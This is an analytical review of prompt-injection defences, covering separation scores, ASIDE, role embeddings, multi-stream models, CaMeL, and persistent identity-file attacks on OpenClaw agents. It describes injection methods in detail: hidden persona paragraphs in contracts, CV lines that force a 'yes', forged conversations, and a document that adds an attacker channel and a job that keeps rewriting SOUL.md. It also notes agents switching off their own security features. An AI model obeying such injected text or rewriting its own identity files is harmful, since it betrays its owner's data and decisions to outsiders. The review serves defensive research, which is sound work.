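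OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 against attacks written by GPT-Red, a model it trained to find them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks from the user succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol, one of the model's three versions. When the attack came through a tool or document, the success rates were 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The ranking of the three can depend on the choice of attacks, since Sol was the weakest in these indirect tests but Schneier reports that it was more robust than the other two on the Gray Swan benchmark.

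Anthropic reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what such an agent encounters, the true success rate of attacks could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers don't choose their scenarios at random, so the real uncertainty is greater.

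The rates for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 may be too high or too low for the newer models that have replaced them. Anthropic has released Opus 5.5, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra among that month's launches. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. But jailbreaks come from the user, while the injections covered here come from documents, and the GPT-5.6 results show that a model's resistance to the two can differ widely.

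None of the rates measures a slanted contract summary, which involves no forbidden action for a test to count.

### What a higher cost buys

Defenders can accept all of this and still count the improvement as real. Anthropic describes every agent that processes untrusted content as subject to injection risk, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI has admitted the problem may never be fully solved. If no guarantee is available, a defense has to be judged by how much work an attack takes. If attempts are independent, cutting the success rate from 1% to 0.2% raises the average number an attacker needs from 100 to 500. Outside a laboratory, each failed attempt may also set the attacker back, because a user might see it, a filter might record it, or the company might close the account.

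Defences can also be combined. Boris Cherny of Anthropic argued for this at the launch of Opus 5, which Willison (2026) quotes him as calling the company's "least prompt injectable model yet". ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* reports him as saying that the attack success rate falls to about zero when Anthropic adds the automatic checks in its coding tool and detectors that read the model's internal activity. That is a developer's claim about its own product, and "about zero" is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking detectors did not stop their attacks, although they agree that detectors take few resources and are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

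They are less willing to call a defence secure just because breaking it is expensive. Encryption is safe because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, while a defence that can be broken in a day on rented processors only delays an attacker who can pay for them. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of attacker. Someone who hides a line in a CV or a web page and hopes it works won't spend a day computing a better one, and a model with a 0.2% failure rate will stop most such people.

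The supplier is a harder case because it can rehearse the attack at little cost. If the purchasing department uses a widely available model, the supplier can buy access to the same one, ask it for summaries of the contract, and reword the paragraph until the summaries favor the supplier. The buyer's assistant then receives only one injection, but it has already worked on the same model. The buyer had no chance to notice the failed attempts because they took place on the supplier's own account.

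## Separate channels for instructions and data, 2025–2026

The supplier can test its paragraph in advance because the assistant, however well trained, reads the buyer's request and the contract as one text. Channel separation keeps the two apart. Some researchers build the separation into the model by marking every token of the contract with its source, in a way that no text in the contract can change. Others leave the model as it is and write software around it, so that the part of the system that chooses actions never reads the contract. The first approach can make the supplier's paragraph less likely to influence the summary, and the second limits the damage if it does.

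### A score for separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure how well a model keeps the two apart. They treat a model as a function g with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. They take a task s, some data d and a short extra request x, which they call a probe. They then compare the model's answers when the probe is in the data with its answers when the probe is in the instructions:

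sep(g) = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

Each g(…) is a probability distribution over possible answers, D measures how much two distributions differ, and the average covers many combinations of s, d and x. A model that joined its two inputs into one string would give the same answers in both cases and score zero.

Nobody can calculate this score directly, because there are too many possible answers and a commercial model may not reveal its probabilities. Zverev and colleagues therefore wrote probes with a one-word answer that would hardly ever appear by chance. In one example, the task is to classify a text as positive, negative or neutral, the text describes a disappointing product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe instead of assessing its tone. The practical score is a fraction:

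separation = (probes answered in the instructions but not in the data) ÷ (all probes answered in the instructions)

The share of all probes that the model answers when they are in the instructions is a rough measure of its usefulness. GPT-4 answered 83.3% of them and had a separation score of 20.8%, so out of every 100 probes, it answered about 83 when they were in the instructions and about 66 of those again when they were only in the data.

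The dataset, SEP, has 9,160 examples. Zverev and colleagues ran it on nine models in 2024, and Chen and colleagues later used it to test GPT-5 and Meta-SecAlign. Zverev's team put instructions in the system message and data in the user message, and also tried to improve the scores with better prompts and fine-tuning. Each cell in the table below gives the separation score, then the usefulness score.

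| Model | Unchanged | With the best prompt found | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% / 83.3% | 95.3% / 96.6% | — |
| Phi-3 mini | 13.3% / 84.8% | 30.8% / 86.2% | 97.0% / 69.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8% / 86.0% | 49.8% / 74.0% | 98.4% / 51.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.3% / 83.3% | 62.6% / 59.7% | 93.3% / 16.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 73.2% / 36.7% | 92.4% / 15.3% | 95.0% / 30.1% |

Newer and larger models in a family tended to separate instructions from data less well. Zverev and colleagues suspect that weak models struggle to do two things at once, while strong ones carry out both the task and the probe. Fine-tuning nearly solved separation but made every model in the table less useful. Only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, each with a good prompt, scored highly on both measures (GPT-3.5 reached 89.5% and 83.2%), though GPT-4 had helped write the dataset. The baseline scores may also be somewhat harsh,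 because developers train models to answer requests in the user message.

The formal definition covers the supplier's paragraph, since x can be any text. The paragraph should turn the assistant into the supplier's representative when it appears in the system message but not when it appears in the contract, so a model that separates instructions from data well would write two different summaries. The practical score would work better for a persona with a distinctive vocabulary, such as a pirate, but it can't detect the difference between these summaries because no single word distinguishes a slanted summary from a fair one.

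### One word, two vectors

Zverev and colleagues concluded that a real solution would probably require changing the model's architecture. A language model first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers from a table. The word "supplier" gets the same vector in the buyer's request as in the contract, so the model has to infer the source from the surrounding text. StruQ's reserved separators mark only where the data begins and ends, whereas a mark in every token's vector would also label text in the middle of page eleven as data.

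*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024), by Wu and colleagues, adds the mark as a second vector. The software gives each token x a level h from 0 to 3, according to who supplied it, and the model computes

vector = E_token[x] + E_segment[h]

The model learns the four segment vectors during fine-tuning, along with its other weights. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *A mechanistic explanation of prompt injection* quotes reported average gains in resistance of up to 15.75% on a set of StruQ's attacks and up to 18.68% on tests of the instruction hierarchy.

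Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the vector instead. Instructions keep their usual vectors. For data, the model takes the numbers in pairs, swaps each pair and changes one sign:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

The vector (3, 1, 2, 5), for example, becomes (−1, 3, −5, 2). The new vector has the same length and is at right angles to the old one, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 + 2 × (−5) + 5 × 2 = 0. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no weights to the model, but the model needs fine-tuning to learn what rotated words mean. In a test of eight angles on Qwen3 8B, 90 degrees gave the best separation.

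The ASIDE paper reports results for six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 52,000 ordinary examples that contained no attacks. For comparison, the same models were also trained with segment embeddings and in a standard version with separator tokens and a prompt explaining which part was data. ASIDE raised the separation score of every model, from 12.3 points for Llama 2 7B to 44.1 points for Mistral 7B. It also lowered the average success rate of injections in the data. BIPIA here refers to a set of test attacks, not the defence of the same name.

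| Average attack success rate over six models | Standard | Segment embeddings | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, attacks in emails, web pages and other text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, attacks in code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ attacks after the data | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ attacks before and after the data | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

Segment embeddings did little or nothing here, although Wu and colleagues had reported clear gains on similar attacks. Training may explain some of the difference, because Zverev and colleagues deliberately left out anything designed to teach models to separate instructions from data, a choice they contrast with earlier work.

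ASIDE's effect also differed between models, which the averages don't show. For StruQ attacks placed before and after the data, the attack success rate fell from 45.3% to 7.6% on Qwen3 8B and from 24.3% to 10.8% on Mistral 7B. The other four models averaged about 50% without the rotation and 49% with it. Even the Qwen3 result is uncertain, because the standard version's rate varied widely between the three runs. The gains were more consistent on BIPIA's text attacks, where all six models improved.

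The researchers describe the loss of usefulness as minor except in Mistral, which answered 25.3% of the probes placed in its instructions, down from 45.0%. They suspect that this measure is faulty, since Mistral did slightly better on AlpacaEval, a general test of answer quality. Llama 3.1 8B lost about 7 points on the probes and nearly 3 on AlpacaEval, while Qwen3 gained 7 on the probes and stayed level on AlpacaEval.

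To test whether the rotation caused the improvement, Zverev and colleagues gave injected requests their unrotated vectors, changing nothing else, and the model followed the requests almost twice as often. They also trained a simple classifier to tell instructions from data using the model's internal activations. With ASIDE, the classifier was perfectly accurate from the start of processing and stayed the most accurate in later layers. With segment embeddings, it also started out perfectly accurate, but its accuracy later fell to about what it was with the standard model. An added vector seems to fade in later layers, which might be why it helped so little.

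In the purchasing department, ASIDE would suit a program that fetches contracts itself. The program would label all twelve pages as data, and nothing the supplier wrote in them could prevent the rotation. But Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges of one request and one answer, and did not consider general chatbots, so a buyer who pastes the contract into the chat box may get no benefit.

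### Role vectors against long forged conversations

*Role embeddings making authorship more salient to LLMs*, an interim report by Panickssery and Ackerman, applies a similar idea to the roles in a conversation. They tested it on many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user's message contains a long fake conversation where the assistant repeatedly misbehaves. The more examples there are, the more likely the real assistant is to continue the pattern.

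The relationship is roughly a power law. If L is the negative logarithm of the probability of a harmful reply and n is the number of examples, then

L ≈ C · n^(−α)

Ordinary safety training raises C but leaves α unchanged, so it only makes the attacker write a longer message. For instance, if training doubles C and α is 0.5, the attacker needs four times as many examples to bring L back to its old value. Panickssery and Ackerman wanted to lower α.

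They fine-tuned Llama 3 on about 2,000 examples while adding one vector to every token from the user and another to every token from the assistant. In the stronger of two versions, they did this at every layer except the last. For a user token with activations h, the change was

h → h − (h·u)u − (h·a)a + 0.5‖h‖u

where u and a are the user and assistant directions, each of length 1. The formula removes whatever the activations already contain in either direction and then adds a fixed amount of "user". A passage that imitates the assistant therefore loses some of the resemblance at every step, although Panickssery and Ackerman think that removing the other role's direction probably matters little.

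Both versions lowered α more than the same fine-tuning without the vectors, and adding them at every layer worked better than adding them once at the start. But the model became worse at continuing sequences of numbers. That task also requires the model to learn a pattern from earlier examples, so the method may weaken a useful ability along with the harmful one. The side effect was smaller with the vectors added only once. Panickssery and Ackerman suggest using role vectors from the start of a model's instruction training, which might avoid the side effect.

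They also note that such training could fail if a model learns to subtract the role vector as soon as it receives it and then carries on as before. ASIDE checks for the same problem by comparing the activations of models with and without the rotation, using a measure on which 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The average never rose above 0.8 at any layer. With segment embeddings it passed 0.9, another sign that the model partly undoes the addition.

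Panickssery and Ackerman also intended role vectors to help with prompt injection, but their reported experiments cover only jailbreaks in the user's own message. Speakers in the imitation conversations had many different labels, so the results are some evidence about forged roles, but not about forged roles in documents.

### Parallel streams

*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single sequence with several that the model reads and writes at once, like the columns of a table, with one column for each role. At every step the model takes in a new row and predicts the next. A token at step t can draw on everything in any column before step t, so the model can still use the contract to answer the buyer, even though the contract and the buyer's messages stay in separate columns.

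Each column numbers its positions from zero, and the model adds a learned vector for the column to each token's usual vector. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary models tended to follow whatever came first. Separate numbering might remove this weakness, because the system message and the data both start at position zero.

Su and colleagues designed the format mainly so that a model could read, think and answer at the same time. To test its effect on security, they trained Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B on harmless examples, once with three columns (system, user and assistant) and once with the same text in a single sequence. They put the attacks in the user column. StruQ's injections placed after the data succeeded 76% of the time on the single-sequence Qwen2.5 and 42% on the parallel version. For Qwen3, the rate fell from 81% to 42%. The success rate of attempts to gain access in Tensor Trust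 fell from about 75% to 55% and 47% on the two parallel models. In the password game Gandalf, more than 95% of attacks still worked on both parallel models.

The parallel Qwen3 followed ordinary instructions much better than the single-sequence version, while the two versions of Qwen2.5 performed about equally. The learned column vector resembles a segment embedding, which did little in ASIDE's tests, so the gain probably comes from the separate columns or their numbering. But Su and colleagues compared only the complete design with the old format, so they can't show which part helped. They also describe their models as small and trained on little data. To use the format, a developer would have to convert training conversations into columns or generate new ones.

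Additional columns could also help the buyer if a model noted the odd paragraph in one of them but left it out of the summary, because monitoring software could still pass the warning on. Su and colleagues trained a larger model, built on Qwen3.5 27B, with eight internal columns for thinking. In 44% of everyday situations that contained something to worry about, it noted the concern internally without mentioning it in its answer, compared with 6% for the original model. The tests did not include a document with an injection.

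Forged messages remain the largest gap in the evidence for all of these designs. Edelman and colleagues reported in October 2026 that attacks combining imitation structure with imitation content could fool every model they tested. The published tests of ASIDE include a simpler forgery, the forged reply from StruQ's tests. When these forgeries came after the data, Llama 3.1 8B resisted about 15% of them with the rotation and 3% without it, based on averages reported by Zverev and colleagues. Qwen2.5 7B resisted about 55% with the rotation and almost none without it. The rotation clearly helps, but a model can still respond to a forged conversation even when every word of it is correctly marked.

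None of the studies reports a separate result for personas either. ASIDE's examples taught the models to work on marked text instead of obeying it. But the supplier's paragraph isn't worded as a command, so it's unclear how a model would treat a rotated statement about its own identity.

### Why the comparison with SQL misleads

Researchers who work on separation often model their approach on the parameterized query, the fix for SQL injection, as Willison did in 2022 and the StruQ team did in 2024. With a parameterized query, the database parses the command before it fills in the customer's text. If a customer types a command as a surname, the database searches for that text as a surname instead of running it.

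In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, objected to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that current language models enforce no security boundary between the instructions and the data in a prompt. In both kinds of injection, a system treats data as instructions, but a database can keep the two separate, while a model only predicts the next token from the tokens before it. He warns that developers who expect a complete fix like the one for SQL may build systems that are safe only if such a fix exists.

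TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports that his alternative is to treat a model as a "confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone without authority tricks into using its authority for them. The centre's word "confusable" implies that the confusion can't be ruled out, so developers should design the surrounding system to limit what a compromised output can do.

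ASIDE and parallel streams partly address the objection by giving the model a reliable signal of where each token came from. Zverev and colleagues compare their aim to the protection that stops a computer from running anything stored in certain parts of its memory. A processor enforces that protection every time, but ASIDE's rotation only gives the model a signal that it has learned from examples how to use. Some injections still work, and a fall from 46% to 28% is weak evidence of a boundary in the centre's sense.

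The comparison fails in another way that better training wouldn't fix. Unlike a database, which can store a surname without understanding it, an assistant has to understand a contract to summarize it. The supplier's words must therefore influence the output, and no design can simply block that influence.

### A planner that never reads the document

Software can keep a document's words away from the part of the system that chooses actions. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two models. In his example, a user asks an assistant to update a to-do list with the tasks in a colleague's latest email. A privileged model has access to the tools but reads only the user's request. A quarantined model reads the email but has no tools. Ordinary software passes material between them and gives the privileged model only a label for it, such as a variable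 name. The privileged model can then have the variable's contents added to the list without seeing them.

In Willison's Dual LLM pattern, the only model that reads an email can't delete anything, even if the email contains an order to delete the user's messages. According to a summary of *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison warned that the pattern would add complexity and make the product worse to use. The pattern also treats whatever the user types as trusted, although a convincing text can trick the user too, according to the same summary.

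The pattern remains vulnerable even when no one tricks the user. Suppose the buyer asks the assistant to send the signed contract to the contact named in it. The quarantined model extracts the address, and the privileged model sends the file to whatever address is in the variable. If the quarantined model has followed an injection and returned a different address, the privileged model cannot detect the change, and the action the buyer requested sends the contract to a recipient the attacker chose.

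CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, fixes much of this vulnerability. Willison says the name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", where a capability is a permission attached to a piece of data. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a Python-like language. A special interpreter runs the program and, when a step requires reading untrusted text, calls the quarantined model, which still has no tools.

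The interpreter also records where each value came from, so it can distinguish an address the buyer typed from one the quarantined model found in the contract, even if the two look the same. Before each tool call, it checks these records against a set of policies. A policy could allow a confidential file to be sent to an address the buyer typed, but require the buyer's approval before the file is sent to one from the contract.

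AgentDojo, the test environment for agents, suits this design because its attacks try to make an agent do something. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of them while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as far more secure than spotlighting, repeating the task after the data, or limiting an agent in advance to certain tools, with a comparatively small drop in completed tasks. Nasr and colleagues did not include CaMeL among their 12 defences. Their method of rewording an injection until it works would be less useful against CaMeL, because the planner never receives the injection. An attacker would have to find a gap in the policies or a user request that gives the document too much control.

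The main drawback is that the planner has to write its program before the document has been read, which doesn't work for some requests. If the buyer asks the assistant to do whatever the contract requires this month, the steps depend on the contract. The same problem arises when a programmer tells a coding assistant to follow a README. Developers also have to write policies for the tools, and strict policies will interrupt users with questions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss in completed tasks will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code, but better planning won't help when the steps depend on a document the planner isn't allowed to read.

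*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, published in October 2026, considers systems in which several agents work together. It describes an attack in which an injection hidden in a database is read by one agent and then spreads to others. Two agents each running CaMeL separately could still have trouble if the second treated every message from the first as a trusted request, because the second agent's planner would then read text that an outsider had influenced. Each message would have to include a record of where its data came from.

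A simpler design may be enough for a narrow product. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) looks for designs that give meaningful protection to each of ten applications, from a basic operating system assistant to software engineering agents, without making them useless. Zverev and colleagues suggest combining ASIDE with CaMeL. In theory, the two fit together well because CaMeL's software already treats the text its quarantined model reads as untrusted, so it could label that text for ASIDE's rotation. This might make the quarantined model harder to divert.

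### The contract under CaMeL

Suppose the purchasing department rebuilds its assistant on CaMeL, and the buyer asks for a one-page summary of the contract. The planner receives only that request. It writes a program that opens the file, has the quarantined model write the summary, and shows the result to the buyer. The interpreter opens the contract and records that its text came from the supplier.

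The quarantined model then reads all twelve pages, including the paragraph that makes it the supplier's representative. Because it is an ordinary language model, it may adopt that role and write a summary that favours the supplier. The interpreter marks the summary as derived from the supplier's text and checks whether it may be shown to the buyer. The check passes, as designed, because the buyer asked to see the summary. The buyer therefore receives the same slanted page as before.

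With CaMeL, the false representative can affect only one page of text. It can't email the supplier, search the department's files for the highest price the buyer would accept, or approve the contract, because the program contains no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. An assistant without CaMeL that had the same tools and accepted the same persona might attempt all three.

The quarantined model can still influence actions that the program already contains. If the buyer had asked for a calendar reminder if the contract renews automatically, the planner would have written a step that depends on the quarantined model's answer. A model playing the supplier's representative could answer no, so the reminder would never appear and the buyer would miss the deadline for cancelling the contract. A policy on tool calls would not block this, because no one has added an action or sent data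 to the wrong place.

### When the text is the product

When an agent books travel or moves files, its actions matter more than the text a model writes along the way. In summarizing, grading and screening, the text is what the user wants, so a defence that controls actions still leaves the most important output to the one model that reads the document.

Restricting the form of the answer only partly protects against injection. A program that grades papers could accept only a whole number from 1 to 10 from the quarantined model, which would keep out false links and pleas to the reader. But a hidden instruction in the paper could still change a 5 to an 8, which the program would also accept. In the experiment that Lin cites, injected text raised average review scores by 2.65 points, and each inflated score might have looked ordinary.

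The purchasing department could rely less on the model's judgment by having the program request specific terms instead of a summary. It could request the notice period, the largest yearly price rise and the liability cap, each with the sentence it came from. Ordinary software could then check that those sentences appear in the contract. The check would catch an invented term, and an omitted notice period would be easier to notice because its field would be empty. This approach would not help with an unusual term that nobody thought to request, and finding such terms is one reason to have a model read the whole contract.

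The program could also give each clause to a fresh copy of the quarantined model. The supplier's paragraph would then reach only the copy that read that part of page eleven, and the copy that read the renewal clause would still be working for the buyer. The supplier could repeat the paragraph in every clause, but a person would notice it more easily across twelve pages. The copies would also miss connections between clauses, such as a definition on page two that changes the meaning of the liability cap on page nine.

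These precautions help least with screening, because a single word can decide the outcome. An employer's program might use the quarantined model to judge whether a CV meets the requirements, and send an interview invitation if the output is "yes". A hidden line in the CV can trigger the invitation by changing the output to "yes". The program would still send it to the correct applicant, at the address the applicant gave, through a step the employer approved.

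## Identity files that agents read at every start, 2026

In every version so far, the supplier's paragraph stops working when the buyer closes the conversation. But some agents keep files about themselves between conversations, and an attacker who gets a sentence into one of those files no longer needs the document. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated an early form of this in 2023, when an assistant resumed a pirate accent after reading its stored memory. By 2026, widely used agents kept their persona in a separate file.

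The best-studied of these agents is OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on its owner's computer. It takes requests through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack and can send email, edit files and run commands.

### A persona in a text file

OpenClaw's official guide *Agent runtime* lists the plain-text files that the software looks for. SOUL.md contains the persona, tone and boundaries; IDENTITY.md, the agent's name; USER.md, a profile of the owner; AGENTS.md, the operating instructions; and MEMORY.md, what the agent has learned. On the first turn of each new session, the software copies the files' contents into the system prompt. The owner can edit these files, and so can the agent unless the owner has restricted its tools.

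OpenClaw's designers want the agent to edit its own SOUL.md file. The *SOUL.md template* ends with a note that the file belongs to the agent, which should update it as it learns who it is. The template also asks the agent to tell the user about any change. Another official guide describes SOUL.md as OpenClaw's high-priority instruction layer.

If an agent can write to these files, an injected instruction can gain authority. Once the agent copies an instruction from a document into SOUL.md, the next session starts with that instruction in the system prompt, among the most trusted text the model reads. Defences that rely on labels then help the attacker, because the label correctly identifies the file the text came from but not who wrote it. A model trained on the instruction hierarchy should follow the injected instruction, and a design such as ASIDE would mark its tokens as instructions.

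MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, found the same weakness in OpenClaw's memory. The software stored text from web pages, user commands and add-ons in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry dates.

If the buyer's assistant worked this way and the supplier's sentence ended up in SOUL.md, deleting the contract would not remove the sentence. When the buyer asked for a summary of a rival's contract a week later, the agent would start that session as the first supplier's representative, and nothing in the new contract would reveal the problem. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that the influence can persist long after the original source is gone.

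Hermes, another agent with a SOUL.md file, scans the file for injection patterns before putting it first in the system prompt, according to Nous Research's *use soul with hermes*. This is a partial safeguard, because a scan would have trouble detecting an injected plain statement of who the agent is in a file that is supposed to contain such statements.

### From a shared document to a rewritten file

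*OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* (February 2026), from the security company research group Zenity Labs, describes how a document can lead to a rewritten identity file. In the scenario, an employee has connected OpenClaw to the company's chat system and Google account. A document that begins like ordinary business text contains an injection further down. When the agent processed the document, it added a chat channel that the attacker controlled, and from then on it took orders through it.

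The researchers then used the channel to have the agent schedule a recurring job on the computer. The job kept rewriting SOUL.md so that the agent would fetch more instructions from an outside server. Closing the chat channel would no longer end the attack, because the job and the altered file would remain.

The document only had to cause one configuration change. It didn't need to contain a persona, since the new identity text came later through a channel the agent trusted. This goes further than role spoofing because, once the channel existed, the software's own records listed the attacker as an authorized sender. A model that attributed every message correctly would still have obeyed.

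Zenity Labs withheld the wording of the injection and gave no success rate. It also claimed that changing the model would make no material difference, but a later study of OpenClaw found large differences between models.

MITRE describes a second demonstration, by the security company HiddenLayer, in which a web page abused OpenClaw's control tokens to spoof a role and make the model run a script. The script added instructions to the agent's startup text, so they persisted in future system prompts.

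*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) points out that OpenClaw's main session runs outside a sandbox by default, usually with the owner's privileges. In theory, an injection could therefore go beyond changing the agent's persona and have the agent switch off its own security features.

### Twelve scenarios on a live installation

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such changes work once an attacker can reach the files. The researchers ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with live connections to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the computer's files. They used their own accounts and kept Stripe in test mode, so no real money moved.

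The paper divides what the agent stores into three groups. Capability covers skills, which are add-ons that can include scripts. Identity covers SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md and AGENTS.md. Knowledge covers MEMORY.md, although half of the knowledge attacks planted a false statement earlier in the same conversation instead of in that file.

Six of the 12 scenarios leak private data, such as login credentials, a passport scan or medical notes. The other six involve actions that are hard to undo, such as refunding customers, cancelling subscriptions or deleting the owner's email.

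In each attack, the researchers first introduced false content or a malicious skill, then sent an innocent-sounding request that used it. They sent the request in a new session unless the attack relied on the conversation itself. One identity attack recorded the attacker's web address in USER.md as the owner's backup location. When the researchers later asked the agent to copy its settings to the backup location, it uploaded the owner's credentials to the attacker.

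An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. Each model was tested on 88 cases, 12 of them unaltered, and the scores are averages over five runs.

| Model | Nothing altered | Identity attacks | Knowledge attacks | Capability attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 85.4% | 89.2% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 75.4% | 83.3% | 71.5% |
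| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 63.1% | 80.8% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 33.1% | 44.2% | 55.4% |
| Average | 24.6% | 64.3% | 74.4% | 68.3% |

Opus 4.6 resisted identity attacks best, but its attack success rate still more than tripled. It made 65.4% of the requested changes to identity files, compared with 85.4% to 96.2% for the other models. When the false content was already in the files, it carried out the harmful action in 60.8% of cases, compared with 76.2% to 93.1% for the others.

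The rise from 24.6% may overstate how much the altered files weakened the models' caution. An agent with no backup location on file would have to ask where to send the backup, and the study counts this as a successful defence. If the tests with unaltered files used the same requests, part of the rise came from the altered files supplying the missing address, not from making the models less cautious.

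Text in a file also had more influence than text in the conversation. The four models acted on a false fact in MEMORY.md in 90.8% of cases on average, but in only 70% when the false fact came earlier in the same conversation. For Opus 4.6, the rates were 80% and 40%. An injection that reaches a file may therefore be more effective in each session, as well as lasting longer.

The capability score combines attacks that put malicious text in a skill's description with attacks that use a script. Opus 4.6 followed the malicious text only 3.3% of the time, but every script attack succeeded. Most models ran the scripts without reading them, so resistance to injected text did not protect them.

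### What the identity score measures

In the first phase of the identity and knowledge attacks, the researchers requested the changes by messaging the agent through Telegram, as its owner would, so the 64.3% is not a success rate for documents that carry a persona. The agent had reason to treat the messages as its user's wishes, and an agent that refused to record its owner's backup address would be of little use. A document would have to cause the same change with far less authority. Zenity's demonstration suggests that this is possible, but neither source measured how often a document succeeds.

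The second-phase scores are more relevant to documents. Wang and colleagues measured that phase separately for changes to identity files and MEMORY.md by putting the false content in the files before the session began, so the scores don't depend on how the content got there. With altered identity files, the four models carried out the harmful action in 80.4% of cases on average.

Wang and colleagues also use "identity" to mean more than persona. Their project page describes the identity attacks as planting trusted web addresses and contacts. A false backup address in USER.md doesn't change the agent's character. The agent still works for its owner and recognizes that credentials are sensitive, but it believes the owner has approved the destination. The equivalent in the purchasing department would be a note listing the supplier's sales office as the buyer's legal adviser. The agent might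 then send the buyer's private questions there while still working as the buyer's assistant.

Some of the 26 identity cases changed the agent's values or rules, but the study gives a single score for all four files. It doesn't show whether a new character in SOUL.md would do more harm than a new contact in USER.md.

### Safety advice in the same files

Wang and colleagues tested three defences on Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest attack success rates. The first added facts to MEMORY.md, such as that refunds are irreversible. The second added principles to AGENTS.md, such as confirming before acting on outside services. The third added a skill with a checklist, which included checking whether the agent could trace an action to a clear instruction from the owner.

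| Defence on Sonnet 4.5 | Nothing altered | Identity attacks | Knowledge attacks | Capability attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 85.4% | 89.2% | 88.5% |
| Facts in MEMORY.md | 8.3% | 36.2% | 35.8% | 76.9% |
| Principles in AGENTS.md | 13.3% | 49.2% | 55.0% | 75.4% |
| Checklist, loaded every session | 1.7% | 9.2% | 17.5% | 63.8% |

With the principles in AGENTS.md, about half of the identity attacks still succeeded, and an attacker who can rewrite that file could remove the principles. The checklist worked much better, but only when the researchers loaded it at the start of each session. When they installed it and left the agent to open it, the agent didn't, and 76.2% of identity attacks succeeded.

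Asking for confirmation counts as a defence, so an agent that questioned every action would score very well. The results for these three defences cover only attacks, so they don't show how often the checklist would interrupt ordinary work.

### Protecting the files from the agent

The study also tested "file protection", which relied on the agent following an instruction in AGENTS.md to show the owner any change that could affect later sessions and wait for approval before writing it. The table shows how often the agent made the requested changes to identity and knowledge files.

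| Changes made | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, no protection | 92.6% | 89.5% | 97.4% | 68.4% | 87.0% |
| Malicious, with protection | 16.8% | 0% | 0% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Legitimate, no protection | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Legitimate, with protection | 13.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 10.0% | 6.2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that current models can't reliably tell malicious updates from legitimate ones, so protecting the files in effect stops the agent from learning. They report in their abstract that the protection blocks 97% of malicious changes, but the averages here give a 94% reduction.

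The trade-off may be less severe than it appears from these figures. The instruction told the agent to hold back all lasting changes, legitimate or not, so an agent that followed it would score badly on legitimate updates even if it could tell which changes were legitimate. The published procedure doesn't mention anyone answering the agent's requests for approval. An owner who had just asked the agent to remember a refund policy could approve the change with one extra message. Requiring approval is more disruptive for updates the agent makes on its own while nobody is watching. An owner who receives dozens of requests may also start approving them without reading them.

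### Later changes and stronger locks

No independent replication of the study is known. The closest later work is *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (2026), which used MEMORY.md to carry an attack between sessions of the unmodified OpenClaw software. But it used models trained on attack examples, so it doesn't test how an ordinary model would respond.

OpenClaw's developers have since limited which agents load some of these files and what an agent can do. A test version from May 2026 stopped sub-agents, which handle work delegated by the main agent, from loading the persona, identity, user and memory files by default, though they still load AGENTS.md. *v2026.8.1*, the notes for an August release, describes a choice of read-only, guarded, workspace or full access for each session. Read-only access should prevent a document from getting the agent to rewrite SOUL.md, but existing sessions without a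 chosen mode keep their old permissions.

OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* guide recommends giving untrusted material to a separate agent with no tools, which summarizes it for the main agent. This resembles Willison's two-model design. OpenClaw also removes common imitations of chat-template markers from outside text. These measures make the first step of an attack harder, but they don't lock the identity files, and the SOUL.md template still includes an invitation for the agent to edit its own copy.

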